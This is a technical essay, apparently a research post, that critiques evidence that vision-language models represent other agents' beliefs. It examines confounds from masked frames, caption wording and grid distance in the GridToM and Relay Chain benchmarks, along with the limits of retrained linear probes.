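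Jeon and Lee's results on BigToM, a benchmark of more natural stories, look similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 69.3% of false-belief questions correctly when asked what the character believes, and 13.0% when asked what the character will do. On true-belief questions, it did better on action (96.0%) than on belief (87.9%). This comparison isolates the effect of wording less well, because predicting an action takes an extra step of reasoning.

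Every first-order question in GridToM contains the word "believe", so a model cannot use the verb to tell true-belief stories from false-belief ones. The word may still bias all the answers towards false belief, which could be one reason for GPT-4o's lopsided scores on GridToM.

#### Asking what somebody sees

The experiments on added clauses and verbs used only text, and mostly older or smaller models. Guo, Ren and colleagues (October 2026) reported a wording effect in current VLMs in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. Each picture shows three or four numbered blocks on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides the largest block from the director, who asks the model to "move the largest block". The expected answer is the largest block the director can see.

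Guo and colleagues compared two prompts that were identical except that one first asked which blocks the director can see. They used 160 scenes and collected five replies per scene for each prompt. The extra question added no information about the scene, but it raised the share of replies that wrongly chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points in six GPT models and by 17 points in Qwen3.8-27B. They found no clear change for Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, which they tested only with the extra question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

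Several controls narrow down the cause. Asking how many blocks are on the table changed the choices of the five GPT models tested by at most 5.4 points, so merely asking a question first does not explain the effect. The models' reports of what the director could see were about equally accurate whatever the second question was, so they had not lost track of the director's view. Asking about visibility first raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points when the second question was which block the director *means*, rather than which one the model will *move*, in the three GPT models that answered every version. Guo and colleagues argue that the visibility question changes how a model interprets the request, so that it takes "the largest block" to mean the largest one in its own view. The share of Qwen's replies whose written reasoning interpreted the phrase this way rose from 12% to 39%.

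The effect can also go the other way. In an earlier version of the task, which Guo and colleagues cite, first asking about visibility raised the average share of correct moves across nine models from 12.0% to 59.3%.

Guo and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors by adding an ignorance clause, "The director does not know about the blocks the director cannot see", and a statement that the director's words therefore refer only to blocks the director can see. After this change, fewer than 1% of replies correctly reported what the director sees but still chose the hidden block. The clause serves here as a premise that settles what the request means, leaving the model to find the right block in the picture.

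## Images that give the answer away

In the false-belief pairs of GridToM and Relay Chain, only the training input labelled 1 has masked frames, so frames can reveal the label just as captions can. Using oracle frames for both inputs removes this cue, but in Relay Chain the frames still show the protagonist in a different place in each of the two layouts. Whether a probe can exploit either difference depends on how much information the model extracts from the images.

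### What masking changes

A GridToM frame measures 420 by 294 pixels and has 70 cells of 42 by 42 pixels each. Closing the green door changes roughly one cell in the omniscient view, but in the protagonist's view it removes almost everything outside the green room, including the corridor, the other two rooms and the white agent. The protagonist's frame then has a large blank area, one agent instead of two and fewer colours, and it no longer changes when the white agent moves. It would look identical if the white agent had stayed in the red room, which would make the yellow agent's belief true.

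A simple calculation illustrates how easily masking could affect a probe. Suppose that, in the weighted average a head computes at the last token, all the visual tokens have equal weight, each blank patch contributes the vector $m$, and the other patches contribute $u$ on average. If a fraction $f$ of the patches is blank, the output is

$$(1-f)\,u + f\,m = u + f\,(m-u)$$

Without masking, the output is $u$. Masking shifts it by $f(m-u)$. This shift points in the same direction in every story, so a linear probe only needs to use that direction as its weights.

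In Li and colleagues' printed example, the yellow agent has entered the green room by frame 19 of 36, so perhaps two of the seven frames the model receives come after the door closes. If masking blanks four-fifths of each, the masked fraction of patches, $f$, is about 0.23. The closed door occupies one cell in each of those two frames, or only about 0.004 of all the patches. Real attention heads weight patches unevenly and could concentrate on the door, but a head can carry information about masking without being that selective.

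Masked frames also leave the model less to infer, much as an ignorance clause does. They omit the move that the yellow agent missed, whereas a model shown the omniscient frames would have to work out that the agent missed it.

This affects one of Li and colleagues' main pieces of evidence, a plot of the activations of a single head in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The activations form four separate clusters, one each for matching and contradicting inputs from true-belief and false-belief stories. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents information from several perspectives. But masking alone would set the matching false-belief inputs apart from the other three groups. If the contradicting false-belief inputs keep their usual caption, the words "cannot see anything" would set those apart too. Only the gap between the two true-belief clusters requires the model to compare the statement with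 the story, and it can do that without taking anyone's perspective, because the yellow agent sees everything in those stories.

Masking cannot explain every successful probe, though. Li and colleagues also trained probes on MMToM-QA, a benchmark built on 134 videos of people searching for everyday objects at home. The benchmark could supply contrasting examples only as text, without masked frames, but they report that some heads separated the labels there too. Differences in wording may have helped these probes, and the GridToM probes may still rely on masking.

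In Relay Chain, the amount of fog also gives a clue to where the protagonist is standing. Fog covers about 50% of the frame for an agent in the middle of the grid and 83% for one in a corner.

### Distance in the oracle view

Majumdar and colleagues' oracle-only arm removes the fog by using oracle frames for both inputs, but it does not change the layouts. The distance between a lever and its gate therefore still predicts the layout perfectly. This distance is not among the three asymmetries Majumdar and colleagues list.

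A head might not need to represent distance. Majumdar and colleagues describe the protagonist in false-belief layouts as standing at the far lever or in a corner. If the gate were in the middle of the grid, all 60 cells more than five steps away would lie in triangles at the four corners. A head that detected only whether the protagonist was near a corner would then distinguish the layouts as well as one that measured the distance to the gate.

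Distance is arguably not a confound. In Relay Chain, an agent sees whatever lies within five steps, so distance determines whether a lever-holder sees the traveller cross. Giving both layouts the same distance would remove the difference in visibility that the benchmark is supposed to test. Similarly, Maxi's being at the playground when his mother moves the chocolate is not a confound, because it is the reason he doesn't know about the move.

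Distance is a confound for the claim that the model encodes what the protagonist can see, though not for the claim that it encodes where the protagonist stands. In the benchmark, every nearby lever has a clear view of the gate and every distant lever has a blocked one, so a head that registers "far from the gate" and a head that registers "cannot see the gate" would respond identically in all 888 cases. GridToM keeps distance constant, but the state of the door predicts visibility just as perfectly there. Separating visibility from its usual cause requires scenes in which the cause is present without the effect, such as a nearby lever behind a wall, or occluders that look alike but differ in transparency.

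The model may also not know that sight ends after five steps. An oracle frame need not show this limit, and Majumdar and colleagues add it to the standard question in several of the prompts they tried, which suggests that the standard question leaves it out. Someone who wasn't told about the limit would probably assume that an agent can see across an open grid. The models' answers to the belief question fit that assumption. Whenever the traveller crossed out of the first lever-holder's sight, all four models answered that the lever-holder had seen it.

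The knowledge question asked whether the lever-holder could tell if the event had happened. When the traveller crossed out of the lever-holder's sight, Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 always correctly answered "no", and InternVL2.5 did so in 89% of cases. When the traveller crossed within sight, all three answered "yes" at least 99% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT distinguished the two layouts less reliably. Because the traveller crossed in both layouts, the crossing alone cannot explain these answers. The lever's distance could have influenced them, and so could an ignorance clause, if the captions for distant levers contained one. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because when the lever was near but the traveller did not cross, Qwen2-VL gave the correct answer, "yes", in only 48% of cases, Gemma-4 in 59% and InternVL2.5 in none.

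Another result from Majumdar and colleagues suggests that the probes may use something present from the start of each scenario. They measured probe accuracy for Qwen2-VL a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each scenario, and at the end. For belief, the best head scored 100% at all four points, and the average over all heads was 69.9% after the first quarter and 69.3% at the end. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the model forms the representation early.

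After a quarter of a scenario, however, the traveller has probably not reached the gate. Frames from that stage could not show whether it will cross or stall, which determines the right answer to the belief question. Distance alone could not produce 100% either, because in some counter scenarios the lever is near but there is no crossing to see. Either the captions already gave the outcome or some other feature, such as fog, marked the inputs labelled 1.

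### GridToM with and without its frames

Models' accuracy on the benchmark's own questions gives some indication of what they take from the frames. Li and colleagues tested people and models with video and captions, captions alone, and video alone. Each cell below lists, in order, the percentage of first-order questions answered correctly in true-belief stories, the percentage answered correctly in false-belief stories, and the percentage of stories for which both versions were answered correctly.

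| Who answered | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 98.1 / 96.6 | 84.6 / 99.8 / 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 / 100 / 6.2 | 14.2 / 100 / 14.2 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 5.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 / 100 / 16.8 | – | 46.6 / 55.8 / 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4 / 43.8 / 13.4 | – | 55.6 / 44.0 / 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 48.6 / 66.2 / 14.8 | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 |
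| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 40.8 / 56.4 / 0.0 | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 |

The third number in each cell, the percentage of stories where the model got both versions right, is the most informative. The two versions have opposite answers, so a model that guessed independently each time would get both right in 25% of stories. With video alone, every model scores far below 25%, so each usually named the same room whether the door was open or closed.

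If every reply named one of the two rooms, the three percentages are enough to work out how the models answered the 500 test stories. With video alone, GPT-4o named the last room the white agent entered in both versions of 320 stories, and the first room in both versions of 124. In the other 56, it changed its answer between versions, getting both right in 28 stories and both wrong in 28. The five models together got both versions right 106 times and both wrong 97 times. Some of the 97 may have been unusable replies, but there is little sign that the models got any information about the door from the video.

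With both captions and video, GPT-4o changed its answer in 31 stories, Doubao in 84 and Qwen2-VL in 118, always correctly. The captions evidently gave these models information about the door that the frames had not. Adding frames to the captions did not consistently help. It raised Qwen2-VL's score for getting both versions right from 14.8% to 23.6%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 14.2% to 6.2%.

A model that always names the first room the white agent entered gets every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. GPT-4o named that room in 94% of stories when it had both video and captions.

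Why models favour the first room is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest that they rely too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief tasks and so overlook the open door. They cite as evidence that GPT-4o and other models do better on true belief with video alone. But with video alone, GPT-4o mostly switched from naming the first room to naming the last, so its true-belief accuracy rose from 6.2% to 69.6% while its false-belief accuracy fell from 100% to 30.4%.

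The captions may encourage the first-room answer. In them, the yellow agent "sees the white agent go into the red room", but no sentence describes it seeing the white agent enter the purple one. In a true-belief story, the reader has to infer this from "can see everything". The word "believe" in the question may add to the bias. But GPT-4o mostly named the last room on the video-only questions, so if those had the same wording, "believe" cannot explain the bias alone.

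The captions contain enough information to answer the questions. Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k, a text-only model related to the vision model in the table, answered every first-order question correctly from them, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4% on true belief and 100% on false belief.

Li and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the number of agents, their colours and which room each had entered. People answered 99.9% correctly, GPT-4o 75.9%, Qwen2-VL 69.4% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video 37.4%. The last two are the models whose activations they probed. If LLaVA-NeXT-Video often cannot identify which room an agent entered, it is less likely to have inferred another agent's belief from the frames, whereas detecting that most of a frame is blank should be much easier.

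### How much do VLMs use the image?

Models can do well on visual tasks without using what they are shown. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a system that answered questions about images scored 19.43% with the images and 17.15% without them. People guessing without the images scored 7.86%, so the system had evidently learned which answers usually go with which questions. *Are You Looking?* (2019) reports similar results for agents that follow written directions through a building, and cites an agent without vision that matched the best systems at answering questions about its surroundings. Researchers still question whether benchmarks really test vision, as in the subtitle of *Seeing without Looking* (2026).

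Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, removed the images from a social task. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one containing a reward. One agent knows which box has it and must help or mislead the other by moving, looking, making facial expressions and talking. Yan and colleagues ran two VLMs with the normal first-person image, with a blank image, and with an image that also showed the other agent's face. They counted how often the second agent ended up at the box the condition called for, where chance was 50%. The table gives averages over their four conditions.

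| Model | Normal image | Blank image | Other agent's face added |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 50% | 47% | 58% |

Yan and colleagues found no systematic sensitivity to the images, although both averages were highest with the face added. In one cooperative condition, InternVL's movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 and its gaze score from 0.12 to 0.54 when the image was blank. A score of 1 means that the knowing agent consistently signals towards the reward, and 0 means that its signals have no clear direction. Yan and colleagues suggest that the original image distracted the model.

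Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Both models scored near chance with the normal image, so removing it could hardly lower their scores. The agents also received the coordinates of both boxes and both agents as text, which gave them much of the information they would otherwise have needed from the image.

Text can make the image less necessary. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's direct access to the image while it was answering but kept what it had already computed. Accuracy fell if they did this before the model had put the relevant visual attributes into words. When they replaced the image-related states with those from a different image, the answers shifted towards that image's content. Supplying the attributes as text made the model less dependent on the image. VLMs can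 therefore use images, but may use them less when a caption already contains what they need, as it does in GridToM.

A model's activations could carry traces of the frames even if its answers make little use of them. A probe could therefore detect masking even when the model's visual performance is weak. But weak visual performance makes it harder to argue that the probe has found a belief the model inferred from the frames.

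### Scenes that differ in one factor

In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) designed an image set, Isle-Brick-V2, that avoids several of these problems. Each of its 144 images shows one LEGO figure and one object. The images cover every combination of nine figure-object pairs, four object positions, two figure directions (facing towards the object or away from it) and two camera angles (from above or from surface level), so there are 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144. One of the questions is whether the figure can see the object.

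In Góral and colleagues' images, no frame is masked, no caption describes the story, and the object's position is the same whether or not the figure can see it. The correct answer depends on whether the figure faces the object. A figure facing left sees an object on the left side of the image and misses one on the right. Each combination of direction and position occurs equally often, so half of the correct answers are "yes", and knowing only the direction or only the position gives 50% accuracy. A linear probe could therefore succeed on a set like this only if the model had already compared the two. Góral and colleagues tested only the models' answers and trained no probes.

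Most of the nine models correctly identified what was in the picture and where the object was relative to the figure, but not whether the figure could see it. GPT-4o answered that question correctly 87.5% of the time, while the other eight scored between 38.9% and 59.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored lowest, partly because it answered 39 times that a toy cannot really see. When Góral and colleagues told the models which way the figure was facing, accuracy improved only slightly, so misreading the figure's orientation was not the main problem. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, since GPT-6 Astra almost never chose a hidden block in Guo and colleagues' director task.

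GPT-4-Turbo also had a default answer, much as GPT-4o did on GridToM. When asked which way the figure was facing, it usually answered "east". It still did so in 31 of 36 images after Góral and colleagues removed the object, in 27 of 36 after they added compass letters, and in all eight photographs of a real person. A default answer can produce a perfect score on half of GridToM, but GPT-4-Turbo scored only 41.7% on the direction question in Isle-Brick-V2 because the directions were balanced.

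Isle-Brick-V2 tests what a figure can see, and its still images don't show anything changing while the figure faces away. A similar test of belief would need one scene in which the object moves while the figure faces away, and a matching scene in which the figure faces away but the object stays where it is.

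## Three control arms: symmetric clause, oracle view only, injected clause

A team that suspects confounds in its benchmark can test for them without composing new scenes. It can rebuild the probe's training pairs from the existing scenes so that a suspected cue is missing or deliberately planted, then retrain the probe. Majumdar and colleagues did this in three ways, which they call Arms A, B and C. If a probe relies on a cue that an arm removes, its accuracy should fall on that arm.

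The only account of the three control arms is seven sentences in an appendix, two of which give the results. Interpreting these results requires working out what each arm could have shown.

The accuracies in the table below assume, as before for Relay Chain's belief question, that the probe labels each activation separately, that Arms A and B use all 888 cases, and that only the matching side of a false-belief pair has the ignorance clause and the fog. Majumdar and colleagues support the last assumption, since they apply the same asymmetric rule when they rewrite captions for counter scenarios. On the canonical extraction, the original way of building the pairs, a probe would score 75% using only the clause, 75% using only the fog, 66% using only the wording of the statement, and 100% using only belief in Relay Chain's sense. The Arm C column covers only true-belief pairs and gives two values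 where the answer depends on a detail missing from the description.

| | Arm A: symmetric clause | Arm B: oracle view only | Arm C: injected clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | in false-belief pairs, the caption labelled 0 gains an "able-to-see" clause | both members get oracle frames and the original caption | true-belief captions gain the ignorance clause |
| What stays the same | frames, statements, true-belief pairs | statements, labels, layouts | frames, and what the protagonist can see |
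| Cues that survive | polarity of the clause, fog, wording of the statement, distance to the gate | wording of the statement, distance to the gate | the clause, if only one class has it; the wording of the statement, if the two members still differ in it |
| Accuracy from the clause | 75% from its polarity, 50% from its presence | 50% | 100% or 50% |
| Accuracy from the view | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy from the statement's wording | 66% | 66% | 68% or 50% |
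| Accuracy from belief | 100%, or 83% if the model takes the added clause at face value | 100% | 100% or 50% |

### Arm A: a clause on both sides

Arm A leaves the frames alone and edits one caption. To balance the ignorance clause in a false-belief pair, Majumdar and colleagues add an "able-to-see" clause to the caption labelled 0. They call this clause counterfactual, because the protagonist is in fact too far away to see the event. With the captions reconstructed earlier, the pair would look roughly like this:

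- *Labelled 1:* "The lever-holder holds its lever. It cannot see the gate and does not know whether the traveller has crossed."
- *Labelled 0:* "The lever-holder holds its lever. It can see the gate. The traveller crosses the gate."

A probe that detected only whether a caption mentions sight would now score 50%, because both captions do. But the negative clause still always goes with the label 1 and the affirmative clause with the label 0, so a probe that responds to "cannot" scores 75%, as before, although Majumdar and colleagues write that the rewrite eliminates the lexical asymmetry. "Know" also remains a cue if the added clause mentions only sight. The captions that Li and colleagues print for GridToM already have this symmetric form, and the two stories can still be told apart by the captions' polarity.

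The rewrite could even make the text more revealing, because the added clause marks the false-belief input. On the canonical pairs, a classifier that uses only word counts cannot distinguish a false-belief input labelled 0 from a true-belief input with the same statement, since neither has a clause about sight. Suppose a linear classifier gives "cannot" in the caption a weight of 3, "can" a weight of −3 and an affirmative "saw" in the statement a weight of 1, adds a constant of −0.5, and outputs "fits" when the total is above zero.

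| Input | Total | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief, "cannot", "did not see" | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | fits | 444 of 444 |
| False-belief, "can", "saw" | −3 + 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 | does not fit | 444 of 444 |
| True-belief, no clause, "saw" | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | fits | 300 of 444 |
| True-belief, no clause, "did not see" | −0.5 | does not fit | 300 of 444 |

That makes 1,488 correct answers out of 1,776, or 84%. No weighting of the same words scores above 75% on the canonical pairs. The gain depends on the true-belief captions having no clause about sight. If they already mention that the protagonist can see the gate, the best score on Arm A is again 75%.

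The fog is also still present, and it marks the same 444 inputs as the ignorance clause. A probe that loses one of these cues can use the other just as well. Measuring what the clause contributes would require removing the fog from the false-belief pairs while keeping the clause on one side, and none of the three arms does that.

A drop in accuracy on Arm A would also be hard to interpret. The caption labelled 0 now describes a lever-holder who can see the gate and a traveller who crosses it. Anyone who believed that caption would accept the accompanying statement that the protagonist saw the crossing, yet the label is 0. If a model tracks what the protagonist saw but treats the added clause as true, a probe on that model would get 300 inputs wrong, one for each false-belief success scenario. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 83%, while the accuracy of a probe that detected only "cannot"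 would not fall at all.

Majumdar and colleagues give no result for Arm A. The omission probably matters less than it seems to, because accuracy on this arm could stay high if the model uses a shortcut and could fall even if it doesn't.

### Arm B: one view and one caption

In Arm B, both members of a pair get the oracle view and what Majumdar and colleagues call the original caption. This removes the fog, the statistical gap between the two sets of frames, and any difference between the captions. Only the statement still varies, as in GridToM's second-order pairs.

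"Original caption" could mean the caption that follows the state of the world and has no ignorance clause. This version would test whether the model can infer from the frames that a distant lever-holder missed the crossing, probably without having been told that sight ends after five steps. The phrase could also mean the caption with the ignorance clause, which would now appear on both sides of each false-belief pair. The clause's presence would then no longer reveal the label, but the model could solve the task largely by reading that the protagonist cannot see the gate and comparing this with "saw" or "did not see". The stated aim of removing the lexical asymmetry fits both versions.

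Most of the shortcuts score lower in Arm B than in Arm A. The clause and fog shortcuts each drop from 75% to 50%, and a head that only checks the statement against the frames drops from 83% to 66%. The oracle frames show the crossing even when the lever is distant, so this head gets both members wrong in all 300 false-belief success scenarios.

The wording of the statement still gives 66%. A probe can improve on that figure without any comparison between statement and scene, simply by adding up separate cues. Both members of a pair have the same scene, so the scene adds the same amount to both totals, and only the statement can make one total higher than the other. If "did not see" adds more than "saw", the order is right in the 588 pairs where the negated statement matches and wrong in the remaining 300, where the traveller crosses within sight. The probe can limit the damage by using two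 other cues, a short distance and a visible crossing, to recognise those 300 pairs and output "fits" for both members. That gets one of the two right:

$$\frac{2 \times 588 + 300}{1776} \approx 83\%$$

No sum of separate cues can score higher than this on Arm B. A higher score requires a head that already carries some result of comparing the statement with the scene or the caption. If the activation does not distinguish the near layout from the far one, the limit is 66%.

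These figures apply to the belief question, but Majumdar and colleagues do not specify which of their three questions the arms used. For the knowledge question, where half of the answers are "yes", the statement's wording alone would give 50% and the best sum of separate cues would give 75%. Arm B would be a stricter test with the knowledge question.

Majumdar and colleagues report that the best head's accuracy on Arm B stays within two percentage points of the canonical extraction "across all VLMs", and conclude that the probe does not depend on the lexical or the view confound. They print neither the Arm B accuracies nor the canonical ones used in the comparison, and the canonical accuracy varies within the paper. For Qwen2-VL's belief probe, it is 81.5% in the main results, 98.1% in the comparison with shuffled labels (averaged over a sample of heads), and 100% in the analysis of partial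 scenarios (for the best head). For LLaVA-NeXT, it is 78.1% in the main results and 91.6% in the shuffled-label comparison. An accuracy two points below the canonical figure could therefore be 79.5% or 98% for Qwen2-VL.

The choice of baseline matters because a probe that adds up separate cues could reach 79.5% but not 98%. Even the lowest candidate, about 76% for LLaVA-NeXT, is above the 66% that wording alone allows. If the pairs are as assumed here and the arm used the belief question, every model's best head must contain something that distinguishes the near layout from the far one. The lever's distance would be enough, as would an ignorance clause shared by both members of a pair.

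Two percentage points is also a small margin for this amount of data. The held-out quarter of the probe set contains 222 inputs if we count both layouts and both statements, so a two-point difference is four or five inputs.

### Arm C: what does "near chance" mean?

Arms A and B remove cues, whereas Arm C adds one. Majumdar and colleagues "inject the ignorance clause into TB [true-belief] captions only". The protagonist's view does not change, so the caption now falsely claims that a lever-holder next to the gate cannot see it. This arm is meant to measure how accurate a probe can become from the clause alone. They report that accuracy "stays near chance" and conclude that a probe cannot succeed using only the clause.

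This result is odd because a classifier should easily tell two classes apart when every input in one contains a particular clause and no input in the other does. Only one head out of several hundred has to carry a usable trace of the clause, and the differences between paired inputs seem to spread widely through these models. At the end of a scenario, the average accuracy over all heads in Qwen2-VL was 90.4% for the knowledge pairs and 94.3% for the intent pairs. A clause found in only one class should therefore give an accuracy close to 100%.

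If both classes contain the clause, it cannot help the probe tell them apart, so 50% accuracy from the clause alone follows from how the data were built. A model that encoded every word of the clause would produce the same result as one that ignored it. The description leaves out which inputs received the clause and which labels the probe had to predict.

The result rules out the canonical false-belief pairs as part of the data, because their fog alone would give a probe more than chance accuracy. The usual pairs of statements also seem unlikely to have remained. In true-belief scenarios, "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing" is the matching statement in 300 of 444 cases, so a probe that responded only to the statement's wording would score 68%. It would score 100% on the knowledge question, because the protagonist can always tell whether the event happened when the lever is near.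 If the canonical probes do detect belief, they should still detect it here, since the true-belief pairs contain the same contrast between matching and non-matching statements.

The false clause may confuse the model about what the protagonist saw, but that alone would not explain an accuracy near 50%. A model that simply followed the clause would treat "did not see" as the fitting statement every time. The newly trained probe could then reverse its weights and would again score 68%. For accuracy to be near 50%, the model would also have to lose the wording of the statement it had just processed.

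The table lists five ways Arm C could have worked. In the last three, the statement is the same in both classes, so only the clause can differ.

| Possible set-up | Expected accuracy from the clause | What a near-chance result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Usual statements, clause only in the caption labelled 1 | 100% | the heads carry almost no trace of the clause or of the statement |
| Usual statements, clause in both captions | 50% by construction | nothing about the clause, but the heads carry almost no trace of the statement |
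| Two copies of each input, clause in one copy, label shows which | 100% | the heads carry almost no trace of the clause |
| Two copies of each input, clause in both | 50% by construction | nothing, because the two classes are identical |
| Two copies, clause in one, scored with the canonical probe instead of a new one | 100% if that probe relies on the clause, 50% if it ignores it | the canonical probe ignores the clause |

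The third set-up fits the stated purpose best because it isolates the clause. It also makes the result the most surprising. The result would be even more surprising if the probe worked on the difference between two activations, as Majumdar and colleagues describe it in another appendix, because the subtraction would leave only the effect of the added clause. Even a faint effect would then be easy to detect if it pointed in a similar direction in most scenarios.

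The last set-up would be the most useful because it would test the probe that matters, the one trained on the canonical pairs. That probe could be expected to score near 50% if it were insensitive to the clause. But Majumdar and colleagues write that they retrained the probes on all three arms, which seems to rule out this set-up.

A sixth possibility is that the probe separates true-belief from false-belief scenarios, as they sometimes describe it. False-belief captions already contain the ignorance clause on the matching side. If true-belief captions contained it too, a probe relying on the clause alone would again score at chance by construction. But the lever's distance from the gate would still differ between the two kinds of scenario. A near-chance score would therefore mean that the heads carry no usable information about distance, which is hard to reconcile with Arm B unless the shared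 captions there supplied the answer.

"Near chance" also doesn't specify an accuracy. With shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn, average accuracies ranged from 47.4% to 52.0%, and the best single head reached 56.0%. If Arm C used only the true-belief half of the probe set, about 111 inputs were available for scoring. With so few, the best of several hundred probes could reach roughly 65% by luck. If "near chance" refers to the best head, it could therefore include a weak but real response to the clause. If it refers to the average over heads, a few heads could have detected the clause perfectly without changing the average much.

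The script that builds Arm C would resolve most of this, since it must specify which captions receive the clause and which label each input gets. As of early October 2026, the paper appears to have no later version, and neither its code nor its data appears to be public. Majumdar and colleagues have promised to release both. Rerunning the arms should then take little compute, because all their experiments on the four main models, including ablations, took about 25 hours on a single H100 GPU.

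In the meantime, other researchers could try the competing set-ups on GridToM, using the annotation file that AnnaLeee has posted. They could take the story in which the yellow agent leaves the green door open, create two inputs that differ only in whether they say "can see everything" or "cannot see anything", and train a probe to tell them apart. This would at least show whether a probe can detect this kind of clause at the last token in LLaVA-NeXT-Video or Qwen2-VL.

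## Does unchanged accuracy show that the probe reads belief?

In Arm B, both members of each pair have oracle frames and the same caption. Majumdar and colleagues conclude from its unchanged accuracy that their probe depends on neither the ignorance clause nor the fog, and they treat the probe's direction as the model's representation of belief. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. If the probe relied on the clause or the fog, its accuracy would fall on pairs without them.
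2. Its accuracy did not fall.
3. Without the clause and the fog, only belief can tell the two members of a pair apart.

### A retrained probe can switch cues

Majumdar and colleagues trained a new probe for the new pairs. Its accuracy shows what information the heads still carry once the clause and the fog are gone, but the original probe may have used something else. Premise 1 would be safe if they had scored the original probe on the new pairs.

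An example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a head outputs two numbers. One averages +2.1 when the statement matches the protagonist's belief and −2.1 when it does not. The other averages +2.1 when the caption contains the ignorance clause and −2.1 when it does not. The two numbers vary independently around their averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the clause appears in every input labelled 1 and in no input labelled 0.

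Each number then separates the classes by 4.2 standard deviations. A probe that uses only one number has an accuracy of $\Phi(2.1)$, or 98.2%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that adds the two has an accuracy of $\Phi(2.1\sqrt{2})$, or 99.85%. Logistic regression weights the two numbers equally because they are equally informative.

| Probe | Pairs used for scoring | Accuracy |
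|---|---|---|
| Original | canonical | 99.85% |
| Retrained | no clause on either side | 98.2% |
| Original | no clause on either side | 75% |
| Original | clause and belief always disagree | 50% |

Retraining hides the original probe's dependence on the clause. Half of that probe's weight was on the clause, yet with retraining, accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points, within the margin that Majumdar and colleagues report. Without retraining, the original probe's accuracy drops to 75%. The clause number now averages −2.1 for every input, so the probe still rejects nearly all the non-matching statements but classifies the matching ones at random.

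The $L^2$ penalty can lead a probe to spread its weight like this even when belief alone would be enough, because the penalty grows with the squares of the weights. If two cues each take the values +1 and −1, a probe can reach a total of 10 with one weight of 10, for a penalty of 100, or with two weights of 5, for a penalty of 50. The two solutions are equally accurate, so the penalty favors the second.

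Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, considered a case where the features caused by a concept are enough to classify every training example correctly, and another feature merely correlates with the concept. They proved that a classifier trained to maximise the gap between the classes will still put some weight on the correlated feature if it helps with the examples nearest the boundary. The proof does not exactly cover Majumdar and colleagues' regularised probes, but it shows that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are sufficient.

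Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found the same gap between a refitted probe and its predecessor in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found, then fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the old one. On the bracket task, the transformer still lost close to a third of its accuracy when the direction was deleted. A new probe can succeed after the deletion if two coordinates both contain the answer, as in $h=(y,y)$. If the first probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate ruins the probe, but a new probe can read the second without any loss.

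Arm B changes the model's input, while Jiang changes its activations. In both cases, the probe could have depended entirely on the deleted cue before refitting and still score well afterward.

The best head may change as well as the probe's weights. Majumdar and colleagues compare the best head on the canonical pairs with the best head on Arm B, but do not say whether they are the same head. One head's accuracy could fall from 98% to 60% while another, previously ranked fiftieth, becomes the best at 97%. This matters for their steering experiments, which use the original heads and directions.

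### How large a drop could go unnoticed?

In the example above, removing the clause lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points because belief alone gave nearly perfect accuracy. If each number separated the classes by 6 standard deviations instead of 4.2, either would give 99.87% by itself, and removing the clause would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, which is less than one of the 222 held-out inputs. Accuracy therefore becomes less useful for identifying which cues a probe uses as it approaches 100%.

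Whether Majumdar and colleagues' probes were near the ceiling depends on which of their baselines one takes.

| Model | Main results | Comparison with shuffled labels | Best head in the timing analysis | Average head in the timing analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 81.5% | 98.1% | 100% | 69–70% |
| Gemma-4 | 94.5% | 100% | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78.1% | 91.6% | – | – |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.3% | – | – | – |

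All of these are held-out accuracies for the belief probe. The figures in the shuffled-label comparison are averages over a sample of heads, but Qwen2-VL's average in that comparison is almost 30 points above its average over all heads. Either the sampled heads must have been more accurate than most, or the probes must have had a different task. In a further test, the best belief probe on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 98.2%. Majumdar and colleagues describe this as equal to or better than the smaller models, but Qwen2-VL's best head had reached 100%.

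Both sets of baseline figures pose a problem for the argument. If the high figures are used, a ceiling effect could hide heavy use of the clause. With the low figures, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT stay below the 83% that a probe can reach on Arm B by adding up separate cues, so their accuracy is not evidence of belief. Gemma-4 and InternVL2.5 are above 90% with either baseline.

The 222 held-out inputs also come from only about 56 scenarios. The four inputs from one scenario share most of their content, so a head that gets one wrong is likely to get others wrong. An accuracy of 98% would have a standard error of 0.9 points if all 222 inputs were independent, and 1.9 points if each scenario effectively counted as one input. Even a perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true accuracy as low as 98.7% in the first case and 94.8% in the second.

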